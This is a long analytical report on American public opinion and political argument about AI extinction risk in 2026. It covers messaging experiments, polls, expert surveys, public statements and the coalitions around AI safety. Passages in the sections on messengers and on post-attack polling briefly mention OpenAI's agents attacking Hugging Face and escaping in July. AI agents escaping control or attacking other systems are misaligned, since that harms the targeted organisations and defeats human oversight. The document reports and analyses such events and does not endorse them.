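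The researchers had thought people might stop making an effort or dismiss the arguments. To check, they had another AI model read transcripts in pairs and pick the more argumentative or dismissive of the two, then turned those choices into a score for each person. After the stronger accusation, participants wrote more and argued back more, but were not clearly more dismissive. The audience of a group under a partisan attack may therefore keep listening but look harder for objections.

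The stronger message also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots generally (*d* = 0.10) and people's willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions (*d* = 0.20). The effect on general trust is a quarter of the smallest conflict-of-interest effect in the foot powder experiments, and the accusation was about only one chatbot.

Trump's claim that Democrats were stoking panic about AI resembles the partisan messages, so it could make Republicans more resistant to warnings from safety groups. It could also make Democrats more receptive, but DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test this because they told people only about bias towards the opposing party. If both reactions occur, average belief in the danger could stay the same while Republicans and Democrats disagree more.

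That division was not yet strong early in the year. In March, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on AI's economic effects, wrote that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Experiments from before September may therefore underestimate how strongly people now react to a partisan label.

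### Warnings of extinction and the people who give them

Many critics of the safety community say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that claim in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. Some read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items differed in content but not in tone.

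The extinction headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Clear after correction for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
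| The same (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| How much impact they would have (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Borderline |
| The same (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | No |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| The same (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | No |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people. In all four groups of the third experiment, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

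This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about Congress or philanthropists, because participants could rate both dangers highly, while officials and donors must divide limited time or money between the two.

Extinction warnings may change beliefs without moving people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. They use a message test with 1,063 respondents to argue that nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations, which have a practical interest in finding effective messages. Their conclusion is compatible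 with Hoes and Gilardi's, because that study measured how people rated the risks, not whether they joined a campaign.

A longer argument can have a larger effect, at least on people who choose to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a talk and discussion at Harvard about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The study had no control group and the audience was already unusually worried, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

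People's belief in a warning also seems to depend on who gives it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to scripts about AI. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

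These focus groups were not a randomised experiment. Engagious also made other changes to the script, including adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole result. Still, the result makes sense, because the incident gave people a reason to worry that did not depend on the executives' motives.

Participants in the first round also supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a required "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Persuading people that the extinction warnings are propaganda may therefore not turn them against regulation.

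A randomised comparison of messengers would be more reliable than focus groups. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains raw data from one such experiment, in which 635 Chinese adults received information attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI. The experiment varied the type of source but not its funding, so it cannot show how people respond when they learn that a donor worried about AI funds the scientist.

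### From one survey to months of political argument

Most of these researchers measured opinions minutes after people read a message. The effect of a single message may fade within days, while people may come to accept an accusation they hear every week as fact. Survey participants also have to pay attention, and Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that their students probably thought harder about the messages than they would have at home, where many people would scroll past both the warning and the attack on it.

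People outside a survey also choose their sources. A Trump supporter may hear the accusation 20 times without ever hearing the warning, while a reader of an AI safety newsletter may hear the accusation only along with a rebuttal. Both may already have firm opinions about Trump, Musk or Anthropic, unlike the students who had never heard of Dr. Martinez. Nobody can therefore calculate from the 28% loss of persuasion how many people stopped believing Jacob Coxon after the president called the danger a hoax. The real effect could be smaller if people ignored the attack, or larger if they heard it often.

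No published experiment appears to have directly tested the accusation about EA. The closest are pilot studies that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, posted on the movement's own forum. In one, about 2,100 American adults rated names such as "effective altruism" and "longtermism", descriptions of the ideas without the names, or both together. In another, about 1,200 British adults rated names with descriptions.

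The British participants liked AI safety slightly more than effective altruism and much more than longtermism, which came last in both countries. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 70% of them would choose "effective giving" over longtermism if they had to pick one. Americans liked "effective altruism" less when they saw only the name than when it was explained, mainly because more of them gave a neutral answer to the name alone. That suggests that many did not know what it meant, which would have let the White House define it for them. But the studies measured how much people liked the names rather than whether they believed warnings about AI, and participants were not shown any accusations.

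A direct test would give all participants the same warning from a safety group and randomly vary what else they read. One group would read nothing more, another a neutral statement of who funds the organisation, a third the same facts with the words "hidden lobby" added, and a fourth the accusation followed by a reply. The researchers would then ask participants about the warning, the organisation, other safety groups and a specific bill. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of the funding information from that of the hostile label, which data from X cannot do.

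Such an experiment would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2. For an effect of 0.1, the size of the general loss of trust in chatbots, it would need about 1,600 in each, or 6,400 across four groups. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited, and either side could easily afford it. Whichever side paid for it would have an interest in the result, so the researchers would do well to publish their methods and predictions in advance.

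## Opinion polls on AI risk: is the worry manufactured?

David Sacks claimed in November 2025 that donors' "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. His evidence was a comparison with China. Polls that repeat the same question over several years are a better test. If donors created the worry, it should have been rare before the safety community's public campaigns began in 2023 and grown as donors spent more.

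### Worry before and after the campaigns

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest answers, from 3,488 adults in June 2026, beside those from earlier years. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

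| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Worry was already common in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when 37% of people were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited than concerned. The only large rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023. The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause and the statement on extinction both appeared in 2023 and may have contributed. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many people were using a capable chatbot for the first time. Pew's yearly figures cannot separate these two possible causes.

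The overall level of worry in Pew's polls barely changed after 2023, although funding for AI safety grew quickly. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to AI safety doubled in 2025 and were on track to almost triple in 2026. If that money was meant to make the public more worried, it had very little effect by Pew's measure.

Although the total held steady, concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell by 12 points from its 2023 level. Expected job losses are a simpler explanation for the rise among the young than a mostly online campaign, though such a campaign might reach them more easily. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

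Our World in Data, a research publication, warns that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare, and the few existing series show different trends. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% to 31% between 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, Fox News found that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points, to 63%, while Pew's figure fell by 2 points. The three pollsters asked different questions, and only Fox's result appears to show the growing fear that Sacks described.

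The period since 2025 fits his theory better. Gallup's figure rose back to 39% in 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans said in a March Quinnipiac University poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April. The share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

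Safety funding grew in those months, but so did the use of AI at work and at school. Gallup also found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Daily users of AI were about as likely to be worried (48%) as Americans in general (50%), so the worry is not confined to people who know AI only from the news.

Pew asks about AI in daily life, not about catastrophe. A campaign about extinction could have made more people fear extinction without changing their answer to Pew. The series is good evidence against the claim that donors created public unease about AI, but much weaker evidence on whether they created the fear that AI could kill everyone.

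Comparing countries could help test Sacks's claim, since widespread worry in a country with few AI safety groups would be evidence against it. Pollsters could make a fairer comparison than the one with China by asking the same question in the same year in several democracies with similar incomes but very different amounts of AI safety funding.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters asked about catastrophe directly in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for slower development. Public First, a London polling firm (not the American campaign group Public First Action), conducted the first major poll, for *Politico*. It surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that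 advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

The same poll asked about one version of the charge, that AI leaders warn of human extinction as marketing to make their products seem more powerful. 26% of respondents agreed, while about half thought the leaders believe what they are saying.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll with a stronger method. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. The adults came from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, so people could not sign themselves up. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

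Two days later, the Quinnipiac University Poll published its own national poll of adults, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

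Other pollsters found similar majorities that month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than half said a slowdown would be good and nearly three in four said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm.

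The 73% and the 63% do not mean that most Americans expect to die. "Could potentially" covers even very unlikely outcomes, and nearly half of the people in Quinnipiac's 73% were only "somewhat" concerned. In the *Politico* poll, one person might call a 2% chance of extinction moderate because the stakes are so high, while another might mean 30%. The 86% is better evidence of what people want because the question mentioned a drawback, though not President Trump's main objection, that slowing down would help China.

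### Differences between the parties

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. It was widest in a September poll described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which asked how serious the risks of AI are. It was narrowest in an earlier survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, which asked about regulation. The *Politico* figures in the table compare people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, while the others compare people who identify with each party.

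| Answer | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Pause development (*Politico*) | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| At least a moderate risk to humanity (*Politico*) | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| More regulation to limit AI's harm (Navigator Research) | 63% | 59% | 4 points |

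Six in ten Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, in a poll taken while Trump was calling the idea a hoax. Even if Democrats or their donors had invented the fear for partisan reasons, as Trump alleged, most of his own voters shared it.

Democrats have not always been the more worried party. Rutgers found that in late 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. Some Democrats may have become more worried because they now associate AI with Trump and the technology executives around him, which would have little to do with the safety community.

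### The worries people rank highest

Runaway AI was not the leading fear in either of two polls, though a campaign about it would presumably have made it so. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) describes an October survey in which the top worries were bad actors using AI for purposes such as cyberattacks (75%) and fake content flooding the internet (72%). About two-thirds of respondents also liked the idea of AI finding information faster, detecting security threats or advancing medicine.

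Worry about jobs is at least as widespread. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Roughly half said so about technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

These rankings are only partial evidence that public worry is independent of the safety community's message, because the community also warns about cyberattacks and other deliberate misuse. But job losses and fake content are not its main subjects, so it can hardly be responsible for public worry about them.

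*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who was mainly worried about his job. He imagined driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also talked about machines killing people, and mentioned *The Terminator*, a 1984 film that came out about 25 years before effective altruism began.

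### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters can get very different levels of support for stopping AI by changing the choices they offer. In October 2025, just under two-thirds of adults told pollsters working for the Future of Life Institute (2025) that they supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The institute had organised the 2023 call for a pause, so it had an interest in the result. Later polls with more alternatives found less support:

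| Poll | What people could choose | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause | just under two-thirds |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | One of four options, including slowing down | 30% |

In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted to stop work on powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who say yes to a pause probably want some kind of caution and choose the strictest option because they weren't offered a milder one.

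Leaving out a middle answer has a similar effect. A CNN poll in September found 75% of Americans concerned about AI's growth and 25% hopeful, according to KOA's *Three In Four Americans Concerned About AI Growth* (2026). These figures add up to 100%, so the question apparently offered no answer for people who felt both. Pew offers one, and 37% of its respondents chose it in June.

A flattering description of one answer can also push people towards it. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and "get it right the first time", while 23% wanted speed even if it led to mistakes. The mention of mistakes may have put people off the second option.

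Advocates sometimes give poll respondents reasons before asking for their opinion. The AI Policy Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, told respondents in June that government tests of AI models would focus on national security dangers such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. It then described what supporters of the tests say. Such a question helps show which arguments persuade people, but it is a poor guide to what they thought beforehand, since few had probably been thinking about bioweapons. The institute says in *New Polling* (2026) that it educates the public about an "urgent need", which is a reason to check its questions before quoting its percentages.

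Critics have made the same complaint about Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the think tank ITIF, accuses the firm of asking leading questions and of testing an exaggerated claim about job losses to see how far it would move voters towards Democrats. But it adds that "none of this means the underlying public anxieties about AI are manufactured". That concession carries some weight because ITIF usually sides with the industry in favouring light regulation of technology.

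Partisan pollsters sometimes ask neutral questions. Blue Rose Research (2026), for example, asked 6,594 people in March how they felt about the speed of AI's progress, and 57% said it was too fast, a smaller share than in the AP-NORC poll six months later. Organisations popular with conservatives, which have no obvious reason to help the safety community, have also found widespread worry. Fox's 63% is one example, and Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI. Biased questions may inflate particular results, but they cannot explain why all these pollsters found worry.

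### What changed after the administration's attacks

Forlini wrote in late September that worry about AI seemed to have grown since the White House began attacking effective altruism. Her evidence was the *Politico* poll, which cannot show growth because it measured opinion only once. Public First conducted the interviews from 13 to 15 September, and Trump's first posts came on the 14th, so many respondents may not have heard the attacks.

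Comparing results from different pollsters is a poor way to measure a trend in worry about AI, because their samples and answer choices differ. In an Economist/YouGov poll reported in May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In mid-September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters thought so. Comparing these two polls would suggest that worry fell by about 20 points over the summer, while comparing Blue Rose's 57% in March with AP-NORC's 64% in late September would suggest that it rose by 7.

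Quinnipiac's two surveys allow a better comparison, because the pollster and the question were the same. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% at the end of September, a change small enough to be chance. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July, Coxon's warning and Trump's attacks all happened between the two surveys. These events may have had little effect on this expectation, or their effects may have cancelled out.

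Navigator found a larger change over a shorter period. In September, 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. By 1–5 October the figures were 46% and 45%, so net favourability rose from −9 to +1. It rose from −1 to +15 among Republicans, and from −10 to +12 among men aged 55 and over.

This could be because the administration reassured its own supporters, but there are at least two other explanations. Republicans' net favourability had been +17 in December 2025, so by October it had almost returned to its earlier level. News of the resignation may have frightened people for only a few weeks, whatever Trump said.

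The September sample may also have been unusual. Net favourability changed by 10 points overall, and if Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, the margin of error on that change would be about 8 points. Groups such as older men are much smaller, so their figures vary more between samples, and the groups that moved furthest in any survey are likely to include some that moved by chance.

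Between Navigator's surveys, Trump held a summit with technology executives, argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". Yet 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit and the order. 83% did not know who Amodei was, so presenting him as the face of "doomerism" would have meant little to most people. Weekly AI use had also risen 7 points since December, to 56%, and more people may simply have found it useful.

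Blue Rose's data seem to point the other way. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI was quickly becoming more important to voters and had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue. But someone can hear far more about AI, decide that it matters and also come to like it better. Blue Rose's March survey found that 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, although most thought it was moving too fast.

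Neither pollster's data isolate the effect of the attacks. Blue Rose collected its figures in the spring, months before the attacks began. Navigator measured opinion before and after a month full of other news, and had no comparison group that heard that news but missed Trump's posts. It also asked whether people liked AI, not whether they thought it dangerous or trusted those who said it was. It would have been more informative to interview the same people before 8 September and again in October, and to ask which messages they had heard. Even then, the effect would have been hard to isolate, because Trump's supporters would have been the most likely to hear his attacks and perhaps the most willing to believe them.

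### Agreeing with a pollster and caring enough to act

Telling an interviewer "somewhat concerned" commits a person to nothing, and few people seem to vote on that concern. In a poll for The Argument, an online magazine, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI could drive humanity extinct but did not name it as one of their top two issues. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued in a discussion of the poll that the danger remains theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives.

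The 6% does not necessarily contradict Blue Rose's finding that AI had overtaken abortion and guns. If most voters name prices or health care, all other issues will score low, and a few points can move an issue past several others.

The low ranking makes it harder to believe that a rich and skilful campaign manufactured the public's fear. A campaign for new laws would need voters to reward politicians for passing them, and it had apparently made little progress towards that by the time of the magazine's poll. But the low ranking is also a problem for safety groups that quote the 73% or the 86% as a public demand for action, because politicians can safely ignore a large majority that will vote on other issues.

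Polls showed signs of a change before the midterms. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in late September that 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Respondents did not have to give up anything else they wanted from a candidate, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would switch their vote. Many people also had not connected the issue with a party. In Navigator's October survey, 44% trusted neither side on AI or were unsure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration.

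## Concern about AI risk outside the movement

Defenders of the safety community often answer its accusers by saying that most people who worry about AI have nothing to do with effective altruism (EA). Forlini reported a form of this reply in September 2026 from critics who thought the White House's attacks on the movement were a distraction from growing public concern. The reply contains three separate claims:

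- Many people outside the movement worry about AI.
- They worry that AI could cause human extinction.
- They reached that view independently of the movement.

Polls support the claim that many people worry about AI, but some may be thinking of their jobs or children rather than extinction. A scientist who does fear extinction may have got that fear from the movement's books. It is hardest to prove that people became concerned independently of the movement, and this matters most to the charge, because a network could in principle have recruited, persuaded or paid its allies.

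### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey of experts dates from 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 who replied was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The audience's median before the Harvard event was ten times as high, so people who choose to hear about extinction are a poor guide to what researchers think.

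The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. A fair summary is therefore that the typical researcher gives it one chance in 20, not that researchers expect a one-in-six chance.

The low response rate is a more serious problem, since worried people may be more willing to fill in a survey about AI's future. If nonrespondents would have said 5% on average, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 7%. If they would all have said zero, it would be 2.4%. The answers are also rough impressions rather than careful forecasts, and they vary with the wording. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human failure to control AI, their median was 10%, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader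 one.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the AI Impacts survey with effective altruism and repeats the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. AI Impacts has close ties to the safety community, having begun as a project of Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. The organisers had a say in the questions, but most respondents were probably outsiders. At least 660 respondents put the risk at 5% or more, whereas the whole safety community had about 400 full-time workers in 2022, many of whom did not publish AI research as part of their jobs.

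Funding from the community cannot easily explain the answers either. In the group's 2016 survey, the median researcher also gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk an official focus only that year.

There is less evidence from later years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 figures as its human benchmark. Kauk asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question, and their median answer was 10%. The models' answers varied much less than the experts' did. This agreement adds little evidence, because the models learned from human writing, including articles about the survey.

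*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many did not know the basic ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about the field were also the least concerned. Someone in the safety community could conclude that people worry once they understand the arguments, while an accuser could attribute the worry to time spent with the community. Worried people may also read more about the subject, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

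The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed more than 150 leading economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters. Transformer reports that most expected AI to far exceed present systems by 2030, although the economists did not expect unprecedented economic disruption soon afterwards. The survey was about capabilities rather than extinction. Wang notes that Coefficient Giving provides most of the institute's money. A university or national academy with no such funder could usefully repeat the 2023 questions with a sample that is harder to dismiss.

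### Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the International AI Safety Report

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists prominent people's estimates of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe. The estimates come from secondary sources, and the people who gave them did not all mean the same thing by "catastrophe".

| Person | Estimate | Relation to the safety community |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | Founder of its oldest institute |
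| Dan Hendrycks | over 80% | Head of the Center for AI Safety |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | Former leader of its largest funder |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Founder of the Alignment Research Center |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | Came from mainstream research |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Came from mainstream research |
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | Critic |

The movement insiders discussed here are much more worried about AI risk than Hinton and Bengio, who are far more worried than LeCun. The three scientists shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, so differences in expertise alone do not explain why they disagree.

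Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. He had believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but changed his mind as he compared chatbots with brains. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it at once, which people cannot do. Bengio had known the safety arguments for years but did not act on them until early 2023, when he saw what ChatGPT and its successor could do and signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause.

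Both men were eminent and financially secure long before they spoke out, so it is implausible that the network bought their opinions. But those opinions built on earlier arguments. Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and others had already described how a capable system might escape control, and the new chatbots made that argument seem urgent. Bengio has since moved closer to the network. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to design safer AI, has received money from the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn. Those gifts came two years after he changed his mind, so they cannot have caused the change, but they give him a reason to stay on good terms with the donors.

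Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on what advanced AI can do, what harm it might cause and how to reduce that harm. The British government commissioned it after hosting the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated members of its advisory panel. Around 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. They recorded their disagreement about whether and when AI might escape human control, and did not recommend particular policies.

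Governments, including several on poor terms with one another, chose the panel for the International AI Safety Report and could nominate sceptics, which makes the report much harder to attribute to a few American donors. The report is not fully separate from the AI safety community, because Britain's AI Security Institute, which supplied its secretariat, recruits from the same small pool of specialists.

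### Who signed the public statements

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It lists its signatories as either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". The scientists include Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. The other figures include the Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Mustafa Suleyman and Emad Mostaque, who then ran AI companies.

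This statement is better evidence than the others that people outside EA worry about extinction in particular, because its one sentence is almost entirely about that risk. But it gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it. Many signatories led or worked for AI companies, which is why critics on the left saw the statement as advertising.

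In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. More than 800 people signed at the launch, including Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI. This is a far wider range of people than in 2023, but they could have signed over any of several dangers listed in the institute's introduction, which included lost jobs and lost freedom as well as extinction.

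The employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible. This is more cautious than Wang's description of it as a call for the government to slow AI development. The statement said that AI's abilities might grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but did not mention extinction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

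*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list that a GitHub user saved on launch day, lists 1,134 signatories. Anthropic, the company with the closest historical ties to EA, employed 533 of them (47%). Most of the other 601 worked for its competitors, including 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. One of them was Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025. Jacob Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned.

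Most of these people took little risk by signing. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, and employees rarely get into trouble for agreeing with their employer. Still, 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed anonymously.

The signatories also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, who had also signed the 2023 statement, wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.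 Adding up signatures from different statements would count people like Schulman twice and hide these differences.

### Allies with other motives

Many of the safety community's allies have been fighting technology companies for other reasons. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published *The Tyranny of Big Tech* in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In 2025 he was among the first to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher, opposed the ban because it would undo a state law that protected children. Bannon mainly warns about job losses.

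Other critics object on religious grounds. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, a writer who worked on Bannon's *War Room* programme and opposes superintelligence, called building something greater than the human mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors". Not all religious critics want AI development to slow down. In May 2025, a group of Christian ministers told the White House, "We do not want to see the AI revolution slowing", and asked for it to accelerate responsibly.

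On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders worries about jobs, electricity prices and extinction. In spring 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe and share its economic gains. Sanders discussed extinction at length when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Transformer concluded that traditional safety concerns were "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Faiz Shakir, a Sanders adviser, accused traditional safety groups of "coziness" with AI development.

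Many local campaigns have little to do with superintelligence. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes a gathering of nearly 200 activists in Virginia, Republicans and Democrats, who feared the environmental and social effects of data centres. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that such campaigns often focus on water use, a problem that some safety advocates think opponents greatly exaggerate. Other opponents of the industry dismiss extinction warnings as advertising, as the technology investor Roger McNamee did in an interview with Woolf.

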